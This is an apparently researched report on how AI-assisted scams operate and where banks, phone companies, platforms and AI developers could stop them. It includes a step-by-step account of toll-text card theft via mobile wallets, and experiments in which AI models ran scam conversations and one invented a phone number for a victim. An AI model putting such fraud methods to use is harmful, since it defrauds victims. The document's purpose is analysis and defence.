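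The new scheme provides a better test. Frontier Economics found that customers lost about 21% less, or £73 million, to scams through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, in the year after October 2024 than in 2023. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million that customers sent, so a decline in payments doesn't explain the drop.

Banks that receive scam payments had the most to gain from improving, because few of them had ever had to refund anyone. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by 23% at most, and some didn't improve at all. Chance could explain part of this pattern, since firms tend to do better after an unusually bad year. But the worst firms had received 25 to 40 times as much scam money for their size as the best, a gap too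 large to put down to bad luck. Firms also told Frontier Economics that the scheme had led them to add or speed up controls.

The evaluation has no comparison group, because the rule applied to every firm at the same time. It also provides little evidence about the scams that cost victims most. To compare the two periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months. Victims of investment scams take about 18 months on average to report them, according to 594 cases handled by Refundee, a company that helps victims claim refunds. The evaluation therefore missed many of the investment scams that took place in the scheme's first year.

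UK Finance makes this objection too, and its figures seem to show the opposite. Losses from payments customers made themselves rose by 19% in 2025, and losses to investment scams rose by 40%. But UK Finance counts each loss when the bank confirms the fraud, so its 2025 figures include scams that began before the scheme started. When Frontier Economics left out investment scams and counted the rest by the date of the claim, the two sets of figures roughly agreed. Neither set shows whether the scheme has reduced investment scams.

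Some scammers may have moved to payments that the scheme doesn't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that people in Britain lost £60 million through international payments in 2025, up from £21 million in 2023. That £39 million increase is more than half of the £73 million fall. Nobody knows how much of the increase the scheme caused, and international scams might have grown anyway. Losses through payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, although the 21% figure already accounts for most of these.

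The scheme also doesn't cover scam payments where the victim and the scammer use the same bank. Which? notes that the number of these payments more than tripled in 2025, but they came to only £9.2 million, so international payments are a much bigger gap.

Banks also spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on extra checks, claims and reporting. Subtracting this from the £73 million benefit leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then considers a less favourable case, in which the scheme caused the whole rise in international scams. After it adds £18 million for scams that victims hadn't yet reported, the result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. This range leaves out the distress that victims avoided and any growth in scams that the scheme prevented.

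Liability seems to make banks try harder to prevent fraud, but only for the payments it covers. Extending liability to cryptocurrency would be difficult, because only the exchange sees where the money goes next. The regulator plans to consult in December 2026 on changes to the scheme, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

### Do refunds make people careless?

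Banks and some economists worry that people who expect a refund will take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. Customers might ignore warnings or falsely report a scam to get a refund.

There is little sign so far of customers being careless or making false claims. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for carelessness in the first 18 months, and a smaller share in early 2026. By value, they rejected 0.5% of claims because the customer had made up the fraud. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because banks told Frontier Economics that carelessness is hard to prove, and a few suspected more false claims than they could reject.

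A stronger reply is that most people could hardly have relied on a refund, because they didn't know about the scheme. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of it. But the survey took place three months after the scheme began, so people could still become more careless as they learn about it.

How much it grows may depend on the scam. Helen believes her investment is real, so the prospect of a refund wouldn't make her more willing to send $85,000. She also couldn't be sure of getting the money back. A shopper who already suspects the seller of a cheap sofa is more likely to take the risk if the bank will cover the loss. The £100 a bank can keep back discourages this gamble because it is a large share of a small claim, but it may also leave an honest buyer who loses £55 on a delivery fee with nothing.

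## What happens when each victim loses little, or sends no money at all?

A buyer who expects no refund for a £55 delivery fee has little reason to report losing it. Without that report, a payment app can't easily detect the scam. The $70 fee in Squire's patio scam looks like a normal payment between strangers, and only the buyer knows that the furniture never came. Even the buyer might think the seller is just late, and might not complain because the sum is small and complaining means admitting to having paid a stranger for a free patio set.

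Fake online shops can go unnoticed for longer because shoppers expect to wait for a parcel. Ford Merrill, a security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), says these shops stay up longer than ordinary phishing sites because people take far longer to flag them.

### Four years of $7 charges

An old card fraud gives some idea of how rarely victims may complain about small losses. In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked a court to shut down a scheme that had been running since at least 2006. Its unidentified organisers had somehow obtained people's card numbers and charged each card between 20 cents and $10, usually only once. In *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010), the agency put the total at over $10 million from more than 1.3 million cards.

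ITBusiness.ca's *Millions plundered from unsuspecting consumers in online credit card fraud* gives slightly different totals of $9.5 million and 1.35 million cards, or about $7 per card. It reports that cardholders noticed only 78,724 of the charges, about 1 in 17, though others may have noticed and done nothing. Refunding those 78,724 charges would have cost the thieves about $550,000. The FTC had received just over 1,000 complaints, or roughly one for every 1,300 cards.

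People who did look at their statements found a name such as "Adele Services" and a toll-free number. The number either did not work or led to a recording asking them to leave a message, and nobody called back. The FTC thought most people then gave up.

More patio buyers would notice the fraud because they are waiting for a delivery, but they may still not think $70 is worth an afternoon on the phone.

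### Toll texts ask for a little and take more

Toll texts look like another small-payment scam. The message seems to come from a toll road and asks the driver to settle an unpaid toll. Other versions mention a missed parcel or a parking fine. The fee is mostly bait, as Krebs on Security's account of the scam makes clear. With Helen as the driver, it works like this:

1. Helen follows the link and enters her card details to pay a toll of, say, $6.99.
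2. The site tries to add her card to an Apple or Google wallet on a phone that the scammers control. A mobile wallet lets a phone pay in shops as if it were the card.
3. Her bank sends her a one-time code to confirm the new wallet. The site has told her to expect a code for the toll, so she types it in.
4. A scammer uses the code before it expires, usually within a few minutes.
5. The scammers wait 7 to 10 days, then sell the phone or go shopping with it.

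Scammers usually load several victims' cards onto one phone. They tap it in shops to buy goods to resell, or gift cards in bulk, according to *Google vows to stop scam E-Z Pass and USPS texts plaguing Americans*. Some fake shops steal cards in the same way at the checkout. Their customers may think they have lost only the price of one cheap purchase, when the scammers have already spent hundreds of dollars at a jeweller's.

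Helen's bank has its best chance to notice the fraud when someone adds her card to a phone she has never used, but Helen seems to have approved this with the correct code. She thinks she has paid a toll. When strange purchases appear on her statement a week or two later, she will probably dispute them, because the bank usually has to refund her. She may never connect the purchases with the text, and then the bank learns that somebody stole her card but not how.

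Toll texts are therefore mainly a way to steal data that scammers later use to make payments. A check on small payments would apply to Helen's $6.99, but the damage comes from the larger purchases that scammers make with her data.

CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses* describes Outsider, a phishing kit whose sellers gave customers step-by-step instructions for generating fake sites with Google's Gemini and other AI tools. Cryptocurrency plays a smaller part. *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) reports that criminals often use it to buy phishing kits, but they steal from victims through the victims' cards.

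### How much have the toll texts taken?

Estimates exist for two of the kits that scammers use to send these texts, Outsider and Lighthouse, the kit with which customers built 200,000 fake sites in 20 days. The estimates don't fit together well:

| | Lighthouse | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Over 1 million | Hundreds of thousands |
| Stolen cards | 12.7 million to 115 million in the US | 3.87 million |
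| Losses | Unknown | $1.9 billion (FBI) or "in the millions" (Google) |

The Lighthouse card estimate comes from Google, which sued the people behind the kit. According to Michigan Public (2025), it covers 32,094 sites that imitated the US Postal Service between July 2023 and October 2024. That is 396 to 3,583 cards per site. According to ThreatCluster's *Dismantling of The Outsider Phishing-as-a-Service Platform*, researchers at Tapetum Labs found a leak in Outsider's systems and counted 123,638 victims' internet addresses on 1,017 phishing domains in five months. That is about 122 per domain. The two kits may differ, and an internet address isn't a card, but this rough comparison makes the upper end of Google's range look doubtful.

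The $1.9 billion for Outsider may not be a count of actual losses either. It equals about $490 for each stolen card, and a spokesperson quoted in *Chinese cybercrime operation that used AI* (2026) called it a "corresponding" estimate. This suggests someone multiplied the number of cards by a standard loss, but scammers may never use many of the cards they steal. Google says in *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* that Outsider's customers took money from hundreds of thousands of people. Even if 900,000 people lost $490 each, the total would be only $441 million.

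Taken at face value, the FBI's figure comes to about $650 million a year across 55 countries. Americans reported losing 13 times that amount to investment fraud in 2025. Outsider is one of several kits, so toll texts and similar scams could still cost victims a great deal in total, but the evidence doesn't show that they cost more than scams like Daniel's.

The people who report toll texts are probably not the ones who lose money to them. Recipients can report a text with a tap, but only once they recognise it as a scam. Outsider's customers sent 2.5 million messages to Android phones during two weeks in May 2026, and recipients flagged 55,000 as spam, about 1 in 45.

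### What have the lawsuits achieved?

Google sued 25 unnamed people over Lighthouse in November 2025, then sued Outsider's operators in June 2026. eWeek's *The Scam Texts Flooding Your Phone Were Built With Google's Own AI* describes the Outsider suit as Google's first against people for using Gemini to run scams. At the same time, the FBI seized thousands of Outsider's domains and about $100,000 from its payment wallets. Outsider's customers paid at least $88 a week for the kit, so the $100,000 was probably subscription money, and seizing it did little for the people whose cards those customers stole.

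Merrill thinks a court judgment could help Google pressure Tencent and Alibaba, the Chinese companies that host most of the phishing sites. He expected Lighthouse's developers to disappear for a while and then come back, perhaps under another name. Outsider has already resurfaced, according to ThreatCluster, a site that collects security research.

Arrests might have a more lasting effect, but Google doesn't know the real names of the people it is suing in either lawsuit. Prosecutors have had people to charge in other scam cases. The US Department of Justice says its prosecutors took action against over 800 defendants in more than 400 cases between March and November 2026.

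### Small payments still have to end up somewhere

The organisers of the $7 charges escaped cardholders' attention but still had to deal with banks. To charge a card, a seller needs a merchant account, which a bank or payment processor provides after checking the business. The organisers invented over 100 companies to apply for these accounts. Each had a website, an office address, a phone number and an "owner" whose identity they had stolen. They ran credit checks to make sure the stolen identities would pass.

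They also recruited at least 14 money mules, who set up 16 companies to receive the proceeds. The FTC's list of those companies includes at least 323 bank accounts in total. Each cardholder typically lost about $7, but the average account took in about $29,000. The main argument against the idea that small payments escape notice is that a scammer with thousands of victims has to collect the money somewhere. Even if a firm can't see anything wrong with a single payment, it may see many signs of fraud in the account that receives them all.

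In 2011, researchers measured how narrow this part of the business can be. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories*, collected nearly a billion links from spam emails over three months. They focused on emails advertising medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Then they placed over 100 orders and looked at which banks took the money. For the 76 orders with payment details, there were only 13 banks. Three of them served the sellers behind over 95% of the spam. (That is a share of emails, not of sales.)

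Spammers could replace almost everything else they used:

| What the seller needs | Supply | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| A web server | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers | On demand, from about $30 a month |
| A domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1 each in bulk |
| A merchant account | Few banks willing to take the risk | Days or weeks, and the old bank may keep money it has held back |

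Banks are wary of these sellers because a customer who disputes a card payment can get it reversed. If the seller has vanished, the seller's bank has to cover the loss. A bank that accepts risky sellers therefore often holds back 10% of their revenue for three to six months.

The spammers in the study mostly sent the goods. Levchenko and colleagues point out that a seller who kept the money and sent nothing would face more disputes and could lose the merchant account. The bottleneck should therefore be tighter for a shop that sends nothing than for one that sends fake watches. But the $7 charges continued for about four years even though cardholders noticed nearly 6% of them. That is up to 787 noticed charges for each invented company, so somebody in the payment system was tolerating a lot of complaints.

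### What happened when banks closed the accounts?

Soon after the spam study, brand and software owners began placing test orders and complaining to Visa and Mastercard about the accounts that received their payments. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 groups of sellers for two years. All but a handful of accounts disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

Losing an account usually didn't put the seller out of business. The table shows what happened when the researchers placed another order after an account had fallen out of use:

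| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints drove sellers away from their banks, but the last row hardly changed. The results differed between products. Among software sellers, no later order succeeded after 6 of 16 complaints (38%), compared with 18% of accounts without a complaint. Among drug sellers, the share was lower after complaints, at 4 of 32 (13%). These numbers are small, but McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to the campaign against pirated software, which covered all the sellers and went after every new account they opened, so banks had little reason to take them on. Members of Russian-speaking forums were soon writing that all the software programmes had closed.

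Drug sellers who stayed in business faced other problems. Some began asking customers for photo identification to keep out investigators. One person who referred customers to such a seller complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. A seller forced to change banks could also lose more than $1 million in withheld revenue.

Closing accounts works best if somebody keeps doing it. The software companies had a commercial reason to, because each pirated copy competed with their products. Google has some reason to pursue the senders of toll texts that misuse its name. But no company loses a sale when a scammer takes $70 for a patio set that doesn't exist, so nobody is likely to spend years making test purchases from the seller.

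Brand owners have continued to target sellers' merchant accounts. IACC's *RogueBlock* describes an anti-counterfeiting trade group's programme that has closed over 5,000 of these accounts and affected over 200,000 websites. That is about 40 websites per account, so accounts still look much scarcer than sites. Sellers have also adapted, and a talk at the USENIX (2016) security conference described "bullet-proof" card processing services that had become essential to online counterfeiters.

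Some payment processors, which earn a fee on every payment, including fraudulent ones, have contributed to fraud. The FTC accused one, Process America, of using unfair tactics to open and maintain scores of merchant accounts for a work-at-home scheme that made more than $15 million in unauthorised charges.

### Do payment apps and cryptocurrency remove the bottleneck?

Merchant accounts were scarce in 2011 because the seller's bank risked its own money. A payment app that moves money instantly between individuals may carry much less of that risk. The scammer can also withdraw the money before anyone complains, since nobody holds back 10% of it for six months. If Socure is right, false accounts are cheap too.

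Scammers today are limited less by how hard it is to open an account than by how quickly a firm closes it. The earlier estimate of 328 accounts to match Helen's loss assumed that the app closed each one after five payments. If the app were as slow as the processors that handled the $7 charges, a single account could take all 1,640 payments.

Making the receiving firm pay for fraud should speed this up, as it seems to have done in Britain. But British banks can deduct £100 from a claim, so they have the least reason to act on small payments, which victims are also the least likely to report.

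Cryptocurrency removes more of the bottleneck, because a scammer can create any number of wallets for free without a bank's approval. But the victim has to buy the cryptocurrency first, and Daniel spent weeks getting Helen to do this. A patio furniture buyer asked to open an exchange account to pay $70 would probably shop elsewhere. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier research in which card networks brought in over 95% of one large online pharmacy's revenue. That was before cryptocurrency was common, but small scams still have to accept the kind of money people already have. The much larger average payment in cryptocurrency scams also suggests that few scammers use cryptocurrency to collect small fees.

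Toll-text gangs avoid having to pool victims' money in an account of their own by letting honest shops take the payment. A jeweller, for example, already has a merchant account, and its bank has no reason to think the jeweller is a criminal. The scammers collect goods and gift cards.

Instead, they need people to enter the one-time codes within minutes and to go to the shops. Brian Krebs says in a comment below his article that the gangs send mules to countries such as Singapore and Australia for this. Gangs using Lighthouse claim to have more than 300 "front desk staff" around the world. Their method also depends on two companies' wallets, Apple's and Google's, and on the banks that approve each new card. That is at least as narrow a chokepoint as the three banks of 2011. Stricter approval of new cards could stop the later purchases even if nobody spots the $6.99. Another code would not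 be enough, because Outsider lets scammers ask victims for PINs and for approvals by text, email or app.

### When nobody pays the persuader

Some people use AI to persuade others without asking them for money. The break-even formula doesn't apply to them, because they don't need to recover their spending from the people they contact. Their limit is how much they are willing to spend. With $10,000, someone could pay for 2,000 conversations at $5 each, or about 667,000 at Squire's figure of 1.5 cents.

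False reviews come closest to ordinary fraud. Suppose a shop posts 500 AI-written reviews of a poor vacuum cleaner, and Helen buys one for $90. Her bank sees a customer paying a real shop for a real product, and Helen blames the vacuum cleaner rather than the reviews. The review site can more easily detect the fraud, because it can check whether the 500 reviewers joined in the same week or write in the same style. If the shop paid somebody for the reviews, that payment would look like any other marketing expense.

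In political deception, the victim may send no money. Someone who stays home after reading a false message about a polling station has lost a vote, and may never learn that the message was false. The platform could notice many accounts posting the same claim, and election officials could notice when people start asking about it. The only money to trace is the campaign's own spending, such as on advertising. This doesn't mean that such campaigns usually work. Changing a voter's mind is hard, and measuring that change is harder still, so neither a count of 667,000 messages nor the low cost of sending them is good evidence of the damage.

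Victims of harassment know about it immediately, but they may keep quiet because they are ashamed, afraid of making it worse, or doubtful that the police will act on messages from an anonymous account. Again, the platform can see who is sending what, but a bank sees nothing because no money moves. If the harasser demands money, for instance by threatening to publish a fake nude picture, the case becomes extortion, and somebody could trace or refuse the payment.

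### Which harms have a payment to watch?

| Harm | Does the victim's money move? | Best place to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| False delivery fee or false shop | Yes, in a small payment | The account that collects many such payments |
| Small unauthorised card charges | Yes, often unnoticed | The merchant account |
| Toll text | Yes, later and in larger amounts | The bank, when it approves the card for a new phone |
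| False reviews | Yes, but to a shop for a real product | The review site |
| Political deception | No | The platform, or the campaign's own spending |
| Harassment | Only if it becomes extortion | The platform |

The claim that cheap content and small payments face no check is wrong about the first three rows, where a firm handles the money and could do more with what it sees. It is right about political deception and about harassment without a demand for money, because bank holds, account closures and refund rules can do nothing when the target loses a vote or a night's sleep rather than money. It is nearly right about false reviews, because the payment gives no sign of the deception.

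## Can the message be stopped instead of the payment?

If a harm involves no payment, only the firms that carry or write the messages can stop it. They also get the first chance to stop an ordinary scam. Daniel's opening text reached Helen at least seven weeks before her bank could have noticed anything odd. If her phone company had blocked that text, there would have been no suspicious payments for the bank or the exchange to catch.

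How much a firm can do depends on what it sees, how often it judges correctly, and whether acting costs it money.

| Firm | What it sees | What it misses | What it loses by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company | The number, where the call or text came from, how many others that number contacts | What callers say, and who they really are | Small fees, and the goodwill of honest callers it blocks |
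| Messaging app | Accounts, contacts, user reports, and the text if the app doesn't encrypt it | The payment | Some honest users |
| Advertising platform | The ad, the advertiser's account, user reports | What happens after the click | Advertising revenue |
| AI developer | The scammer's instructions and the model's replies | Who receives the message, and whether they pay | A subscription or small usage fees |

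### A friendly message is harmless by itself

A bank can compare a payment's amount and payee with the customer's earlier payments. A text asking how the dentist went has no comparable features to check, and it looks the same whether a scammer or a friend sent it. This is largely why the filters that Gressel and colleagues tested flagged none of the romance-baiting chats.

A filter also has far more chances to make a mistake. Suppose Helen and Daniel exchange 50 messages a day for seven weeks, or 2,450 in total. If a filter wrongly flags one honest message in 1,000, an honest couple who wrote as much would have a 91% chance of at least one false alarm. The filter could wait for several suspicious messages before raising an alarm, but that would give the scammer more time.

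Some firms, such as WhatsApp, can't read the messages because they encrypt them so that only the sender and recipient can. PPC Land (2026) describes a partial solution on Messenger, which Meta also owns. If a chat with a new contact matches a common scam pattern, such as a suspicious job offer, the app warns the user and invites them to share recent messages for an AI to review. But Helen would have to agree to share Daniel's messages, and she already trusts him by the time he mentions investments.

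### What do detectors of synthetic speech and text measure?

Developers train a voice detector on recordings labelled real or synthetic until it picks up small differences between them. The detector gives each new recording a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real recordings. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds as the AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real recording. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

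Detectors can do very well on public collections of recordings. *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.98 and an accuracy of 95.7% on one of them. But *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes a test in which leading detectors' AUC fell by about half on deepfakes circulating in 2024, many of them on social media. Halving an AUC of 0.98 would give 0.49, which is no better than guessing. The usual explanation is that detectors learn the quirks of the recordings they trained on.

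Fakes are harder to detect in phone and video calls. Apps compress speech and remove background noise, and *AUDDT* (2025) notes that laboratory recordings often omit these steps. *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) warns that noise and telephone lines cause detectors to miss fakes and raise false alarms. Most detectors also analyse a finished recording, but a potential victim needs the warning during the call.

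More realistic training helps detectors catch fake voices. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) tested detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of real speech. In real-world conditions, one of the best retrained systems caught 88.2% of fakes fed in directly, but 76.3% of those played aloud into a microphone. A scammer might therefore avoid some detection just by holding a phone up to a loudspeaker.

Recognising real speech can be just as difficult. In *AT-ADD* (2026), a detection challenge, the top systems did much better on some collections of genuine speech than on others. On one collection, they recognised between 17% and 80% of the recordings as real. The system that scored 17% was good at catching fakes, but it would be useless on a phone line where callers sounded like the people in that collection.

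AI-text detectors often measure how predictable each word is, because language models tend to choose likely words. They have little to measure in a short text message, and a scammer can reword it. A developer can build a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, into its model's text, but this doesn't help detect text from other developers' models. Even a perfect AI-text detector couldn't reliably identify scams, since many honest people use AI to write or translate messages and some scammers write their own.

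### Why an accurate detector raises so many false alarms

Suppose 1 call in 10,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate calls. In a million calls, it catches 95 of the 100 scams. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate calls, or about 105 for each scam it catches.

If Helen gets five calls a day, she will hear a false alarm about every three weeks and get a scam call about every five and a half years. By the time a scam call comes, she will probably have learned to ignore the warnings.

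Real detectors would do worse, partly because they detect synthetic speech rather than scams. The last row below shows the result if half of scam callers use a synthetic voice and 1% of honest callers do too, such as automated appointment reminders.

| Detector, per million calls | Scams flagged | Honest calls flagged | False alarms per scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of scams | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
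| Catches 76.3% of scams, as with fakes played aloud | 76 | 9,999 | 131 |
| Catches 95% of synthetic voices, honest or not | 48 | 19,398 | 404 |

Like a payment check, a detector is more useful where scams are more common. A bank could run it only on calls from customers who ask to send money to a new account. If 1 in 200 of those calls were scams, the first detector in the table would raise about two false alarms for each scam, and staff could call back all the flagged customers.

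### Can a phone company check who is calling?

A phone company can check a caller's number without listening to the call. Scammers often make a false number appear on the recipient's screen, which is called spoofing. In the United States, the company where a call starts can attach a digital signature, and the company that delivers the call can check it. With the strongest signature, the signing company confirms that it knows its customer and that the customer has the right to use the number. The company confirms only where the call entered the network when it uses the weakest.

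Older parts of the phone network can't carry the signature, and calls from abroad often get only the weakest kind. A scammer can also rent a number legitimately and pass the check. Daniel probably did something like this, since he had no need to imitate anyone else's number. The signature can't show that the number's real owner is honest, just as a bank's name check can't show that a payee is.

### Scammers have to repeat themselves

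A firm can identify a scam by how many people receive the message and how many report it, without judging the wording. Daniel's opening text probably went to thousands of people, and the phone company could see that all the copies came from one number. Android users reported about 1 in 45 of the texts sent by Outsider's customers. At that rate, texts sent from one number to 1,000 strangers would be reported about 22 times, and the company could block the number after five reports.

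AI makes scam messages harder to block by writing each one differently. But scammers still reuse phone numbers, devices, websites and wallet addresses, which cost more to replace than words. In 2022 Meta found a network of at least 100,000 accounts posing as American soldiers in war zones and sending millions of messages a week, according to the Reuters articles collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The flattery from any one account might have looked ordinary, but a firm could see that the accounts shared the same story by comparing them.

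Finding these patterns only helps if the firm acts on them. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers who had messaged them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. In October 2024, somebody took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to boast about cryptocurrency profits. The recruiter estimates that she and her friends sent Meta more than 100 reports. Meta took the account down only after at least five of her military contacts had lost money, including a former colleague who lost C$40,000.

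### What does a platform lose by removing scam ads?

Meta may have been slow partly because policing scams costs it money. In internal documents seen by Reuters, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but didn't give one. A Meta representative later said "real scams" might have accounted for 3% to 4% of revenue, which The Media Leader puts at $5 billion to $7 billion.

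The documents also put Meta's revenue from "higher risk" scam ads at $7 billion a year, which is close to that range. Meta showed users these ads 15 billion times a day, which implies that scammers paid about $1.30 to show an ad 1,000 times.

Getting a reply through an ad costs much more than having a model hold the conversation. In November 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz ran test ads promising returns of 10% a week. They reached over 20,000 people and drew more than three dozen inquiries. He had planned to spend about $300, so each inquiry cost at most about $8, not counting agency fees. That is more than 500 times what Squire paid a model to hold a conversation. To cover the advertising alone, a scam that takes $70 would need about 1 in 9 of the people who inquired to pay, while one that takes as much as Helen lost would need about 1 in 14,000. One small test can't establish a typical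 price, but it suggests that small-payment scams rely on free listings and messages, while investment scammers can afford to advertise.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Such a threshold makes sense if wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as letting 19 scammers continue. Meta charged advertisers below the threshold more for their ads, a policy it called "penalty bids". If this doubled the cost of an inquiry to $16, the $70 scam would need more than 1 in 5 people to pay, but the investment scam would need only 1 in 7,000. Penalty bids are therefore least effective against scams that take the most money from each victim. Stone said scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly in tests after Meta introduced the policy.

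According to the documents, the team vetting advertisers in early 2025 also couldn't take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. That is less than 4% of what higher-risk scam ads brought in over the same length of time. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

Meta has shown that it can remove many more of these ads. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's advertising revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Meta had cut user reports of scam ads by 58% worldwide over 18 months. That fall is encouraging, but it could also mean that users stopped reporting ads because nothing happened when they did.

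### Does it help to verify advertisers?

A platform can check advertisers' identities instead of judging every ad, which makes it harder for a banned scammer to return under another name. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta estimated in its documents that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, or about $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue.

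Taiwan made Meta verify everyone who advertises there. Before the rule, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan broke the company's policies on scams or banned products, and unverified advertisers were responsible for twice as much of it as verified ones, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2025). Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. Taiwan's government reports a 96% fall in investment scam ads, but it had also built an AI system to scan ads and a website where people could report them, so Meta's figure is better evidence of the effect of verification alone.

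Some of the scam ads moved to other countries, because when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often elsewhere. Meta's staff concluded that verification would mostly relocate scams unless it applied worldwide. Horwitz's test fits this pattern, since Meta's system wouldn't run his ads in Taiwan or Singapore but accepted them in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

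Meta (2026) aims to get 90% of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70%. It says the remaining 10% will come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. But 10% of its 2024 revenue would be about $16 billion, more than twice what it earned from higher-risk scam ads, so the plan depends heavily on how well Meta identifies low-risk businesses. Scammers can also try to cheat the checks. Consultants hired by Meta found that some advertisers in China used AI to produce false documents.

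Regulators may change the financial incentives. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused Meta of failing to detect fake accounts created to post large numbers of scam ads. The Commission wants Meta to find out who its advertisers are and exchange warnings with banks. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would have been about $9.9 billion in 2024, compared with the $1 billion in penalties that Meta anticipated in its documents. The finding isn't final, and Meta "firmly" rejects it, according to the Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

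### Can AI developers cut scammers off?

An AI developer can see the instructions behind the messages. If a scammer has a model hold 164,000 conversations about patio furniture, the wording may differ for each buyer, but the model's instructions are probably the same. The developer could look for that repetition and close the account. It would lose little money, since the conversations cost only about $2,460 in total.

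OpenAI's ban on the Cambodian network shows that a developer can find scammers among its users. It doesn't show how many others OpenAI missed, though Gressel and colleagues' interviews suggest there were many. A banned scammer can also open another account or switch to another company's model.

Open-weight models are a bigger gap. Their developers publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable hardware can use them without the developer's knowledge. Many people rent access from a hosting company instead. In Squire's experiment, only GPT and Grok ran on their developers' own servers. Amazon hosted the two Claude models, which aren't open-weight, and smaller companies hosted the other six. A hosting company could monitor its customers and ban scammers, but nobody can do that if a gang runs the model on its own computers. The developer can't recall the files, so releasing safer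 versions later doesn't remove the old ones.

### Calling back on a known number

People can defeat an impersonation, however good it is, by contacting the real person another way. A scammer can make a grandson's number appear on Helen's screen, but if she hangs up and dials the number herself, the call normally goes to her grandson's phone.

A person verifying a call mustn't use a number that the caller supplies. In Squire's experiment, DeepSeek gave the guarded buyer an invented phone number, from a range reserved for fiction, in eight conversations, and the buyer paid every time. The buyer couldn't test the numbers because the experiment didn't allow phone calls. A real scammer could give a working number and answer it.

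The Canadian colleague who lost C$40,000 thought he was talking to a friend, because the messages came from her real account. Phoning the friend would have exposed the scam. Fideuram's chairman did get confirmation by phone, but it was the supposed lawyer who made the call. If the chairman had called the lawyer or Intesa's chief executive on their usual numbers, he would probably have learned that the deal was false.

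Companies can also require a second person to approve large payments. Suppose a convincing scam fools each approver 30% of the time. It would fool both 9% of the time if they check separately, but 30% of the time if the second trusts the first. Fideuram's finance director was a second person, but acted on the chairman's request.

These checks are most worthwhile for large payments. If a callback costs $5 in staff time and one payment request in 10,000 is false, the expected loss on an unchecked request for $123,000, the average loss in business email compromise, is $12.30. The call is worth making even if it exposes only half of the false requests. For a $70 payment, the expected loss is less than a cent.

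A callback wouldn't help Helen with Daniel, because he isn't imitating anyone she knows. She could look up his trading site in a financial regulator's register, as long as she finds the register herself. The patio buyer could simply pay when the furniture arrives.

### Laws that reach beyond banks

The European Union and Australia have both decided that banks shouldn't carry the whole burden. The EU's planned payment rules would require phone and internet companies to take steps to detect and stop impersonation on their networks, including faked caller numbers, according to The Portugal Brief. The rules would also bar large platforms and search engines from carrying ads for financial services from firms that aren't authorised in the customer's country, Finextra reports. That should block many ads for fake trading sites, but it wouldn't stop a text like Daniel's.

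Under the same rules, a bank would have to fully refund a customer tricked by somebody posing as that bank, provided she promptly reported the fraud to the bank and the police. The bank would then have 15 business days to pay or justify a refusal, and if it blamed her, it would have to prove she was grossly negligent. This refund is much narrower than Britain's because it doesn't cover fraud by somebody posing as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser.

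A negotiator quoted in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal* says that a platform where the fraud started would, in certain cases, have to reimburse a bank that had refunded the victim. But if the bank owes no refund, as in Helen's case, the platform has nothing to reimburse.

Customers could also set their own payment limits. If a customer raised her limit by app or phone, the increase would take effect after four hours by default. That might be long enough for a callback, but it would do little to stop a scammer who has spent seven weeks gaining her trust.

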